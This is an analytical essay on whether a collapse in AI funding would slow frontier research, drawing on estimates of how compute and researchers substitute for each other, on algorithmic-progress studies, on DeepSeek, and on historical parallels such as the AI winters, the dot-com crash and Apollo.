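If the lab instead lost 90% of its staff and kept its chips, its remaining research effort would be the same, because the example gives staff and chips equal weight. If it lost 90% of its chips and *σ* is 0.5, even an unlimited number of researchers would raise its effort only from 18% to 20% of the original level.

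Even if researchers could completely replace experiments, a tenfold cut in compute would make progress 4.3 times slower, because the lab would still need chips to train its models.

### Opposite answers from the same data

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated *σ* for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek from 27 observations, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. When they compared compute per employee with pay relative to the price of compute, they found a *σ* of 2.58, which makes compute and researchers strong substitutes.

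Then they replaced compute with the number of experiments a lab could run near the size of its largest models, and *σ* was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but the margin of error includes zero, so the result suggests that the inputs are almost perfect complements.

A simplified example shows how the same history can produce both results. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and labs buy 100 times as much of it per researcher. That is a strong response to the price, with a *σ* of 2. But suppose the largest models have also become 100 times bigger. An experiment near that size now costs ten times as much relative to pay, yet each researcher runs as many of them as before. Measured in experiments, labs have not responded to the price at all, so *σ* is 0.

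The data cannot settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, an estimate they acknowledge "could be badly wrong". This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, which accounts for much of the second result. The first result is also fragile, because *σ* fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just inside the range for complements, when they calculated the price of compute differently.

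Growth since 2012 counts against strong complementarity between researchers and raw compute. The compute available for AI experiments has grown perhaps a hundred-million-fold, while the number of people working on frontier AI has grown perhaps a few thousandfold. If each researcher could use only a fixed amount of compute, most of it would now be useless, and labs would not pay so much for more. But this does not rule out strong complementarity between researchers and the number of experiments they can run, because the models grew along with the compute.

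Under that version, the damage from a bust depends on what the lab wants to build. If its research and training compute both fall tenfold, it can still run as many experiments near the size of its next model as before, but only a tenth as many at the size of its current best model.

### Could a lab hire its way out?

To add researchers to the time-horizon model, Whitfill and colleagues replace the compute for experiments with a mixture of compute and staff, in which staff have the weight *α*. The growth of the time horizon is then proportional to

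(1 + (1 − *α*) × *λ*/*β*) × growth of compute + *α* × *λ*/*β* × growth of staff

They take *α* = 0.67 from an estimate for OpenAI, which gives people two thirds of the weight in research. With *λ*/*β* at 0.95, compute growth gets a weight of 1.31 and staff growth 0.64. Compute gets more weight because it is also used to train the models. It has also grown much faster than OpenAI's staff, which has grown only about 1.6-fold a year.

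Halving compute growth alone therefore costs about 45% of the pace, and halving hiring growth too brings the loss back to 50%. The second case is more realistic in a bust, because the same investors pay for both. The table shows some other combinations, starting from fourfold compute growth. (With this starting point, halving compute growth alone costs 43%.)

| Research compute grows | Staff grows | Pace of progress |
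|---|---|---|
| 4-fold a year | 1.6-fold a year | 100% |
| 2-fold a year | 1.6-fold a year | 57% |
| 2-fold a year | 1.26-fold a year | 50% |
| 1.5-fold a year | 1.6-fold a year | 39% |
| 1.5-fold a year | not at all | 25% |
| not at all | 1.6-fold a year | 14% |

The lab would have to multiply its staff by 6.7 every year to keep its old pace after the growth of compute halved. A lab with 1,000 researchers would need 300,000 in three years, far more than exist.

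Extra programmers help even less in the AI Futures Model. It assumes that 100 times as much parallel coding labour only about doubles research effort, while ten times as much compute for experiments multiplies it by 2.5. If both relationships hold over a wide range, a lab that lost nine tenths of its compute would need about 440 times as much coding labour to restore its research effort. The labour assumption covers people or AI agents writing code in parallel, and someone with a better idea of what to test could contribute much more.

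### Pay, poaching and layoffs

Labs' budgets suggest that researchers matter less than the weight of 0.67 implies. In this kind of formula, a lab gets the most from its budget by dividing it in proportion to the weights. Anthropic's research budget for the first half of 2026 included about $6.5 billion for compute and about $3.2 billion for researchers and everything else, so researchers would have a weight of about a third. With that weight, halving compute growth would slow the time horizon's growth by 47%.

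Labs value a few people far more than average pay suggests. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. In 2024, Google paid about $2.7 billion for a deal with the start-up Character.AI that brought back Noam Shazeer, who co-invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Such sums make sense only if a lab believes that one person can save it a great deal of compute, or that losing that person to a rival would be very expensive.

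They also mean that pay could fall a long way before researchers left the field. A researcher who earns $5 million because three labs are bidding might accept $1 million if none of them were. In an industry-wide bust, spending on staff could therefore fall much further than the number of researchers. (A lab that gets into trouble alone has no such protection, because its rivals can still pay.)

Losing researchers has so far done little visible damage to labs that kept their compute and went on hiring. Leaders of OpenAI's work on GPT-3 were among those who left to found Anthropic in 2021, but OpenAI still released ChatGPT in 2022 and GPT-4 in 2023. All eight researchers who wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer had left Google by 2023, yet Google remained at the frontier. Neither case shows how much faster the labs would have moved if these people had stayed, and both labs could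 afford to replace them.

The start-up Inflection AI raised $1.3 billion in 2023 and was planning a cluster of 22,000 H100 chips. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of Inflection's roughly 70 employees, including two of its founders, and Inflection gave up competing at the frontier. The chips were no use without a team, although Inflection had also struggled to find a profitable product.

Layoffs are harder to learn from. Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division in October 2025, but it was reorganising while its AI spending rose, and it spared the new group it had just spent heavily to staff. In a real financial crisis, a lab could try to dismiss its least productive researchers first and lose less than a proportional share of its output. But the best researchers can most easily find work elsewhere, and they may leave before any further layoffs.

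### Do better algorithms need more compute?

A lab that keeps good researchers may still find that their best ideas help only in large models. Language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, according to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of past gains in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

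Gundlach and colleagues removed improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed without each one. No single change they tested had doubled its efficiency. Together with the switch to transformers from the LSTM, an older design that processes text one piece at a time, the changes raised efficiency only 7.9-fold. Multiplying the separate gains would have given a 21.7-fold increase, so the improvements partly overlap.

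The researchers then trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of quality, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. The researchers extended these trends to 2023 training budgets, added estimates for methods they did not test, and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text account for 88% of this gain. Both help large models more than small ones, so the total gain might be just 20-fold for a model trained with 10^16 FLOP, about a millionth of the 2023 budget.

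Some of what looks like algorithmic progress therefore comes from growing budgets. If a lab invents nothing but trains a larger transformer every year, its efficiency seems to improve by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against an older transformer. The apparent progress would end as soon as the lab's budget stopped growing.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* had searched data on published models for gains that grow with scale and found them negligible. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, which change one thing at a time, are a more direct test. But their largest transformer had only 29 million parameters, and extending the trend to models thousands of times larger magnifies any small error in it. They also did not test better training data or the reinforcement learning that produced reasoning models after 2023. They cite an estimate that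 reasoning models brought a gain equivalent to a tenfold increase in pre-training compute.

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a lab with a small budget gets less out of the best known methods and may not recognise the next one. The transformer's advantage was modest at small scale, and a method could make small models worse but large ones better. A lab that can run only small experiments would reject such a method.

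This is hard to reconcile with the optimistic conclusion about legal caps in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, because an improvement that takes little compute to develop may still need a large training run before it is useful. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise interprets the findings of Gundlach and colleagues as evidence that a shortage of training compute could slow AI progress even if research went well.

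Human insight can still produce large improvements. Anthropic attributed the unusually big gains in Claude Mythos Preview, a model from spring 2026, to its human researchers and not to help from AI. It did not publish the details, so outsiders cannot tell how much compute the researchers needed to make these advances or to use them.

### When AI does the research

AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs, so headcount is a worse measure of a lab's research labour than it used to be. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors produced eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, though Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

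METR researcher Kwa (2026) estimates how much the extra code raises researchers' productivity. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI has not sped up the rest of their work, writing eight times as much code makes each of them about √8, or 2.8, times as productive. Kwa lowers this to about 2.5, partly because AI writes longer code and people ask it for programs they hardly need.

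Kwa then applies a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of research is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. By this formula, if researchers were 2.8 times as productive, research would be 1.8 times as fast. The same productivity gain could instead make up for losing about 70% of the lab's research compute, as long as the AI needed no chips.

But AI researchers do need chips. The table uses Greenblatt's formula and assumes the lab keeps all its human staff but cuts its experiments and AI researchers by the same proportion.

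| Share of research labour done by AI | Research effort after losing half the compute | Research effort after losing 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 35% |
| Half | 62% | 26% |
| 90% | 53% | 14% |
| All | 50% | 10% |

Human researchers would partly make up for missing compute, especially by doing work that AI cannot do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks that complement each other, so cheaper AI labour helps less and less while people are the bottleneck on the remaining tasks. The model leaves out the compute needed for experiments. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's finding that AI at Anthropic could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw signs that this might change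 soon.

### How much of Anthropic's speed-up came from compute?

METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly thanks to AI, which looks like evidence that labour can replace compute. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. The size of the acceleration is less certain. METR's estimate ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4-fold when it includes other labs' models.

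However, training compute doesn't include the compute used for experiments. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a lab whose researchers become twice as productive has a strong reason to give them twice as much compute, because they have more ideas to test. Under Greenblatt's formula, 55% of the combined gain would then come from AI and 45% from compute. Applying that split to the 80% of the speed-up that METR attributes to AI reduces AI's own share to 44%.

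The calculation assumes that Anthropic expanded its research compute in step, and that extra chips cost no more than its existing ones. The second assumption is doubtful, since Anthropic was paying a premium for short-term compute in the third quarter. But the argument fits what staff told METR. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, quotes one researcher as "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". METR also expected no serious shortage of compute for experiments over the following year. That forecast is reasonable for a company with more than $100 billion in the bank, but we can infer little from it about a company that has lost its funding.

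### Can better judgement replace experiments?

AI could save compute by choosing experiments better. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this on eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model described the experiments to run and drew conclusions from the results, while a separate AI agent, the same one in every run, wrote the code. Each attempt could use a single H100 chip for up to 40 hours. The researchers also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per problem, and compared the models with the best human attempt on each problem.

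Claude Opus 5.5 used computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it would need about 10 hours of computing to reach a score that took an expert 23. This efficiency has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

Models have become much faster at finding a good solution, but the quality of their solutions is improving more slowly. Measured by the best solution after the full 40 hours, their performance has doubled every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, as often happens in real research, the efficiency of the two models they tested roughly halved, although four problems are too few to be sure of this.

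None of the 540 AI solutions that were examined contained a truly new idea, and neither did any of about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs. The models mostly combined or adjusted methods from the literature. The human experts did the same and invented nothing new either, so the lack of new ideas may be due to the problems being short as much as to the models' limits.

A lab that loses half its compute can't simply make up for it with a model that is twice as efficient. The test measured compute across experiments run one after another, so a twofold gain means finishing in half the time on the same chip, which is different from working with half as many chips for the same length of time. The problems were also small enough for one chip, whereas the frontier research questions that are most expensive to answer concern very large models.

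The AI's judgement itself takes compute. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. Of the $282, $100 paid for 40 hours on the H100, at an assumed rent of $2.50 an hour, and most of the rest paid for running the AI agents. Making an earlier model, Opus 5.0, think longer between experiments made it about 1.4 times as efficient but raised the total cost by 53%.

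Better judgement would also not close the gap between a lab that lost its chips and one that kept them. If a lab learns twice as much from every hour on a chip, it also misses out on twice as much knowledge when it loses an hour. A lab with a tenth of its former compute might learn as much as it did two years earlier, but still far less than it would have with all its chips.

The exception would be a feedback loop in which better research judgement leads to better models, which have better judgement still. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling time into the AI Futures Model, the probability that improvements in research judgement alone could sustain such a loop rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that judgement improves as fast in frontier research as on their small problems. If it does, a lab that already had enough chips to start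 the loop might need few more.

### Does scarcity make researchers more inventive?

Some people expect a shortage of compute to improve research, because labs with plenty of chips have less reason to use them efficiently. DeepSeek is the usual example. US export rules prevented it from buying Nvidia's best chips, so it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. The final run took 2.8 million chip-hours. Meta had used about 31 million chip-hours on the faster H100 to train the largest Llama 3.1 model, which V3 matched or beat on most benchmarks when it came out in December 2024.

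Several methods made this possible:

- V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each piece of text, which saves most of the computation.
- It stores its working memory of a long text in compressed form. DeepSeek had introduced this method in its previous model, V2, where it reduced that memory by 93% compared with an earlier DeepSeek model.
- DeepSeek did much of the training arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16 bits.
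- Its engineers reserved part of each chip for communication and scheduled the work so that chips could calculate while they exchanged data.

The last of these was necessary because of the H800's slow connections, while the others would have saved money for any lab. It is therefore the best evidence that scarcity can direct what researchers invent.

The widely cited price of $5.6 million for DeepSeek's V3 covers only the final training run, at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. It excludes earlier research and experiments, according to DeepSeek's report on the model. If final runs made up the same share of research compute at DeepSeek as Denain and Wu estimate for OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax, all the compute behind V3 would have cost roughly $25 million to $60 million.

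DeepSeek also built on work that richer labs had paid for. Google developed the transformer and an early large-scale version of the approach that uses only part of a model at a time. Nvidia and other chip companies had worked out 8-bit training. In September 2024, OpenAI showed with its o1 model that reinforcement learning could teach a model to reason at length before answering. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. DeepSeek has acknowledged that the web pages it used for training contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may also have benefited from OpenAI's investment.

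Models also cost less to train when they are developed later. Amodei argued in January 2025 that V3 came close to American models that were seven to ten months older, and that the cost of reaching a given level of capability was falling about fourfold a year. On that trend, the delay alone would cut the cost by half to two-thirds. Amodei runs a competitor and supports export controls, so he had reasons to play down DeepSeek's achievement. Even if his figures are right, DeepSeek may also have made real gains in efficiency, since V3 took about one-eleventh as many chip-hours as Llama.

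DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. If scarcity made research better overall, he would have had little reason to complain. Scarcity more likely changes which problems researchers work on, so they find more ways to save compute and fewer methods that need a lot of it. Many easily forgotten labs were also equally short of chips and produced nothing memorable.

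DeepSeek was short of compute, but it could study the papers of labs that had more, learn from their products and avoid some of their failed approaches. If the leading labs all lost their funding at once, more companies would have a reason to use compute more efficiently, as DeepSeek did, but they would have no better-funded lab to learn from.

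## What happened to research when funding collapsed before?

Many of AI's funders have twice lost interest at about the same time. Histories of the field call these periods AI winters and usually date them from 1974 to 1980 and from 1987 to 1993. Progress was disappointing in both, which seems to support the claim that AI research slows when it loses funding.

Slow progress can itself cause a loss of funding. If a funder cuts a programme because its methods have stopped working, the research might have slowed even with a full budget. A cut unrelated to results, such as one caused by a war or a stock-market crash, is a better test of whether losing funding slows research.

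### The 1970s

Britain's Science Research Council had helped to pay for a large AI department at the University of Edinburgh, and by the early 1970s it was worried that British AI wasn't delivering what researchers had promised, according to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025). It asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician with no background in AI, to review the field. His 1973 report was harsh, especially about robotics. It was also less independent than it looked, because the council had steered Lighthill beforehand, as Agar shows in *What is science for?* (2020). The historian Thomas Haigh writes in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, that the council wanted grounds for withdrawing its money from one Edinburgh laboratory.

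The American cuts began with the Vietnam War. Most of the country's AI money came from DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency. In 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the department from funding research without a direct military use. Congress soon repealed it, but the department kept following it. Roland and Shiman report in *Strategic Computing* (2002) that DARPA's inflation-adjusted funding fell steadily from 1970 to 1976.

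George Heilmeier, who ran DARPA from 1975 to 1977, kept the budget of its computing office flat while inflation reduced its value by about a tenth. He also made researchers promise concrete results by set dates. Basic research fell from about 60% of the office's spending at the start of the 1970s to 42% in 1980. In a budget of constant size, that would be a 30% cut in basic research. The figure for AI may differ because the office also funded other work, such as computer networks.

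AI funding hardly collapsed in the 1970s. DARPA's funding for AI at the three leading universities, MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, did not "even diminish much", according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). The Stanford Research Institute suffered more because it had built its AI work around a mobile robot, and DARPA moved money out of robotics. The AI group of the main American computing society grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978. Membership measures interest rather than discoveries, but it would be unlikely to almost triple in five years if the field were very short of money.

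Speech recognition lost its main funder, DARPA, which had spent $3 million a year on it from 1971. At least one of the resulting systems came close to the programme's goals, but DARPA and the researchers disagreed about the tests, and DARPA ended the programme after five years. It did not fund speech recognition on a large scale again until 1984.

IBM continued its own research because it hoped speech recognition would create a new market for its mainframe computers. Instead of programming a computer with rules of grammar, its researchers let it learn from large amounts of text which words tend to follow each other. Haigh's *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, describes how by 1984 their system could transcribe speech with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, although a mainframe had to work overnight on each sentence. The statistical approach was standard by the early 1990s. DARPA's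 withdrawal may have done the field little harm, but only because IBM had its own reason to fund the research.

### The bust of the late 1980s

The second AI winter followed a commercial boom in expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist by applying hundreds of hand-written rules. The computer maker DEC said two of these systems saved it more than $40 million a year. Start-ups sold tools for building expert systems, along with Lisp machines, expensive computers designed to run Lisp, the programming language most AI researchers used. In 1983 DARPA announced Strategic Computing, a programme that was to spend $1 billion on AI and faster computers over ten years.

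Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in *Communications of the ACM*, explains why the expert-system market collapsed. Companies had bought the systems to save on experts but then needed new experts to maintain them. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining expert systems, and few customers could afford that many.

Research does not always suffer when commercial returns fall. The makers of Lisp machines were ruined when ordinary workstations from companies such as Sun became powerful enough to do the same work for less money. Researchers benefited, because they could now run their programs on cheaper computers.

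DARPA's AI cuts began after Jacob Schwartz took over its computing office in 1987. The office's budget for AI and robotics fell from $47 million that year to less than $31 million in 1989. Schwartz ended a project to build a self-driving military vehicle and cut spending on expert systems from $5.2 million in 1988 to $3 million by 1990.

Other parts of the government were still increasing their spending when the cuts began. The table uses the National Research Council's figures for federal spending on basic AI research.

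| Millions of dollars | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA | 41 | 44 | 36 |
| Rest of the Defense Department | 17 | 15 | 15 |
| Civilian agencies | 23.5 | 26.5 | 35 |
| Total | 81.5 | 85.5 | 86 |

In 1988 DARPA spent $8 million less than the year before, and civilian agencies spent $8.5 million more. The civilian agencies were already expanding, so they may not have been responding to DARPA, and the figures end before DARPA's deepest cuts. South Korea also increased its AI funding during the late 1980s and early 1990s.

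Private money was harder to replace. Investors stopped funding AI start-ups. One start-up, Teknowledge, had a DARPA contract to develop a general tool for building expert systems. When the contract ended, the company closed its research division and went back to consulting. Attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, fell until about 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s.

Universities were more stable. Haigh found no sign that they dropped their AI courses or that established professors left the field in large numbers. Graduate students and junior researchers were more vulnerable to cuts because their positions depended on grants. In industry, some of the work continued under other names, such as "business logic" for rule-based software. Counting only research labelled "AI" therefore overestimates the decline.

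### Did the money or the progress fail first?

Schwartz cut AI funding because he thought the field's main methods had already failed. They worked on small problems but not on large ones, and he doubted that more money would change this, comparing the effort to rowing to the Moon. He spent more on speech recognition, where researchers were making progress, and began to fund neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules. When a funder moves money from failing methods to promising ones, the cuts may not be the reason the failing methods progress slowly afterward.

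Another part of Schwartz's office is a fairer test, because poor results cannot explain its funding shortfall. Stephen Squires managed DARPA's work on parallel computers, in which many processors work on a problem at once. His programme was going well, but general limits on government spending left him with $24 million in 1986 instead of the $40 million he had hoped to spend, and he received only about $20 million in 1987.

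The work continued despite the cuts. In April 1987 a company that Squires supported introduced the second version of its Connection Machine, which had twice the clock speed of the first and memory chips that held 64 times as much. This doesn't show that the cuts were harmless, because the designers had started before the cuts took full effect, the chip industry supplied the better memory, and the navy and the US missile-defence programme paid for some of the machines.

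AI research in 2026 is closer to Squires's situation than to that of expert systems, because the methods are still improving quickly. If the autumn's credit squeeze or something worse cut off funding now, it would interrupt research that was working. The field might therefore lose more progress than it did in the AI winters.

### How neural networks survived

Today's AI grew out of neural networks, which had little funding to lose in either AI winter. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, they were already unpopular when Geoffrey Hinton, later their best-known advocate, began his career in the 1970s, and he struggled to find a university that would let him study them. By the 1980s, the main AI textbooks ignored or dismissed them.

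Research continued mostly outside the leading AI laboratories. In 1986 Hinton and two colleagues showed how to train a network with several layers by tracing its errors backwards and adjusting each connection. Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, used this method to recognise handwritten digits. Ten years later its technology was reading bank cheques. AT&T, like IBM with speech recognition, paid for the work because it could use a system that did one narrow job well.

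Small public grants helped too. CIFAR, a Canadian research institute, helped bring Hinton to Toronto, according to Toronto Global's *The Toronto region AI origin story*. In 2004 CIFAR started a programme on neural networks, led by Hinton. *AI in Canada* puts the programme's budget at about one million Canadian dollars a year. About a dozen researchers, who otherwise worked at their own universities, met twice a year to discuss their unpublished work.

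They could manage on so little because they didn't have to pay to develop their chips. Nvidia had designed its graphics processors for video games and then released software that let scientists use them for other calculations, as IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* explains. In 2012 Hinton and two of his students used two of these gaming cards, which had sold for about $500 each, to train AlexNet, a neural network that easily beat its rivals in an image recognition competition. The training took less than a week.

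The cheap chips made training far faster than it could have been in the late 1980s. Training AlexNet took about 5 × 10^17 operations. The second Connection Machine, one of the most powerful computers of that period, could perform 2 to 10 billion operations a second on large problems, so one training run would have taken roughly one and a half to eight years. Researchers would also have needed more than a million labelled photographs, which nobody had collected yet.

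Larger AI grants in 1988 could therefore have brought the breakthrough forward somewhat, but probably not by two decades. Neural-network researchers spent much of that time waiting for computing to become cheaper, which required little funding.

### Would cheap chips rescue AI again?

Gaming sales no longer fund most of the development of AI chips. In the three months to October 2025, Nvidia earned $51.2 billion of its $57.0 billion revenue from data centres and $4.3 billion from gaming. If demand for AI collapsed, no other industry would be ready to buy most of these chips.

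Some progress would continue, because makers of phones and laptops also want smaller and more efficient transistors and would keep paying chip factories to develop them. But they have much less use for the fast memory and the connections between thousands of chips that large AI models need, so improvements in these would probably slow the most.

Chip progress before the AI boom gives a rough idea of the slower pace. When games were still the larger market for graphics chips, the chips' performance per dollar doubled about every two and a half years, or grew about 1.3-fold a year. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, if labs' spending were flat and chips improved at that rate, the time horizon of AI models would double every 34 months instead of every 23.

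A small grant also doesn't go as far as it used to. At $2 per chip-hour, a million Canadian dollars would pay for about an eighth of DeepSeek-V3's final training run. A group like Hinton's could still test unusual ideas on small models, but it could not count on another industry to make frontier-scale experiments affordable.

### The dot-com and telecoms crash

Between March 2000 and October 2002, the Nasdaq, the stock exchange where most young American technology companies sold their shares, lost 78% of its value. This made it much harder for these companies to raise money, regardless of how their research was going. It also meant that investors expected less from their products, so either scarcer funding or lower expectations could have caused a fall in research spending.

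*Financing Innovation and Growth* (Brown, Fazzari and Petersen, 2009) tested whether American high-tech companies spent more on research in years when they earned more cash or sold new shares. Both had a significant effect on young companies but not on mature ones. The effect was large enough that changes in the supply of finance could explain most of the research boom of the 1990s.

*Public Entrants, Public Equity Finance and Creative Destruction in the High-Tech Sector* (Brown and Petersen, 2007) describes in more detail what happened when the boom ended. It compares companies that joined the stock market after 1970 with those already listed, across six industries including drugs, computers and electronic components.

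The newcomers had few sources of money besides selling shares, because many were making losses and owned little that banks would lend against. The leading newcomers had raised an average of about $20 million from venture capital, but more than $1 billion each by selling shares to the public.

Research spending at the newcomers rose during the boom and fell during the crash, in line with their share sales. At the established companies it hardly changed. If the crash had mainly reflected worse prospects for the technology, the established companies should have cut their research too. (The newcomers may have been working on riskier products whose prospects worsened more. Brown and Petersen adjust for changes in demand, but no such adjustment is perfect.)

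This is good evidence for the first step in the claim, that firms cut research budgets when they expect lower returns, at least for firms that depend on outside funding. It also suggests that such firms react quickly, whereas the studies of tax credits found that companies took years to adjust fully. Neither paper tests whether the cuts led to fewer inventions.

In 2000, young companies did about 24% of the research by publicly traded American companies. If they had cut their research by a third and other companies had kept theirs the same, the total would have fallen by 8%. Frontier AI is more exposed to a funding collapse because two young companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, do so much of the research, although OpenAI depends on investors far more than Anthropic does. Today's established companies may also be less secure than established companies were in 2000, since some now sell shares to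 pay for AI.

Telecoms companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cables for internet traffic that was slow to arrive. Global Crossing and WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002, but their cables still worked. Later owners could carry traffic cheaply because the original investors had absorbed much of the cost, and the internet kept growing. Data centres built for AI would stay useful for less time after a collapse, because AI chips become outdated within a few years, while fibre can last for decades.

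The internet also did not need ever larger investments to keep improving. A commenter on the blog of Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, argues that a crash would therefore slow AI more than the dot-com crash slowed the internet. Todd agrees that a large and lasting fall in investment would slow AI a lot, but adds that new advances might bring investors back before the cut had its full effect.

### After Apollo

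Crewed flight to the Moon shows what can happen when the only major funder loses interest in a technology that works. The budget of NASA, the American space agency, peaked in 1966 at more than 4% of federal spending and fell to about 1% by 1975. Congress had other priorities, including the Vietnam War, and after 1969 the United States had already won its race with the Soviet Union. Technical failure did not cause the cuts, which started three years before the first Moon landing.

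Money that NASA had already spent carried the Apollo programme through six Moon landings. But NASA stopped producing the Saturn V rocket in 1968, cancelled three planned landings in 1970 and made its last landing in December 1972. Nobody has walked on the Moon since, and no American astronaut flew in space between July 1975 and April 1981.

Lost funding stopped progress much more clearly in the Apollo programme than in the AI winters. The Apollo example applies to AI only as far as the two are similar.

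| | Apollo | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | About $26 billion over 13 years, or roughly $300 billion in today's money | As much as $828 billion on infrastructure by five companies in 2026 alone |
| Main funders | The US government | Customers, shareholders, cloud companies and lenders |
| Value of partial results | A rocket that cannot quite reach the Moon has few buyers | Models that fall short of AGI earned Anthropic $17 billion in three months |
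| What remains after a cut | Knowledge and designs, but no production line | Trained models, published methods and several years' use of the chips |

AI is even more expensive than Apollo was, which makes it harder for a new funder to replace the old ones. But AI has more funders, who pay for different reasons, so a single vote in Congress or one company's bankruptcy could not end the work. The funders could still all withdraw at once, because many of them depend on each other's success.

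The greatest difference between the Moon program and AI development is the value of partial results. NASA could not fund a Moon landing by selling shorter flights, whereas an AI lab can sell each model and use the income to develop the next. IBM and Bell Labs supported speech recognition and neural networks for similar reasons, long before either technology came near human ability. As long as better models bring in more money than they cost to develop, firms can still have an incentive to improve them even if investors stop believing in AGI.

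The National Research Council points out that Apollo mostly applied science that engineers already understood, while Strategic Computing needed fundamental advances. AI research today involves both kinds of work. Training a larger model with known methods is closer to Apollo, and would probably stop soon after funding ended. Looking for a better method is closer to what Hinton's group did, and a few people could continue it on a small budget, though they would have trouble testing their ideas at full scale.

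Apollo also lost its funding partly because it had succeeded. AI firms could similarly lose much of their incentive to develop AGI, even while AI remained profitable, if one company gained such a lead that its rivals gave up or if existing models became good enough for most customers.

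## Who would pay if private investors withdrew?

By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's compute was costing about $40 billion a year. Anyone who replaced private investors would need money on this scale. The candidates are technology companies that profit from other businesses, governments, rich people who want AGI for its own sake, and universities and non-profits.

### Profits from other businesses

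Google and Meta could each fund a frontier lab from advertising alone. In 2025, Google's parent, Alphabet, generated about $165 billion in cash from its operations, and Meta generated about $116 billion. Running a lab with Anthropic's compute bill would use about a quarter of Alphabet's cash or a third of Meta's.

In 2026 the companies were spending most of this cash on infrastructure. If they lost their AI customers, they could stop building data centres to serve them, which would free far more money than a research lab needs. They would also still have reasons to do research, because better AI helps them choose advertisements and keeps a rival from replacing their search engine or social network. But a company with only these motives wouldn't need AGI, and might settle for models that do such jobs cheaply.

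Meta's work on virtual reality gives some idea of how long shareholders would wait. Its Reality Labs division lost about $77 billion between 2021 and 2025. By November 2022, Meta's share price had fallen by about three quarters from its peak, and Altimeter Capital, later one of Anthropic's main investors, had publicly asked the company to limit its spending on virtual reality to $5 billion a year. Mark Zuckerberg, who founded Meta and controls about 60% of the votes, laid off 11,000 employees that month and another 10,000 the following spring, but he let Reality Labs' losses grow from $13.7 billion in 2022 to about $19 billion in 2025.

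So a founder with a majority of votes can protect a favourite project for years. But Meta was very profitable throughout, and even $19 billion is less than half of Anthropic's yearly compute bill. Google's founders also hold a majority of votes. Microsoft and Amazon have no shareholder with that much control, so their managers would find it harder to ignore investors who wanted the money back.

### What founders' votes can and can't do

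Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh its mission and the people it affects alongside its shareholders' profits. Its directors can therefore accept lower returns more easily than those of an ordinary company. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) defines the mission as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This doesn't oblige the directors to develop AI quickly, and they could use it to justify slowing down.

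Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% of the votes through a single special share that carries no right to profits. Selling ordinary shares doesn't reduce that majority, so the company can raise money without the founders losing control. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that only one of the company's five classes of shares is for sale. Business partners mostly hold shares without votes. A separate trust elects most of the board, and its members have no financial interest in the company. But Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

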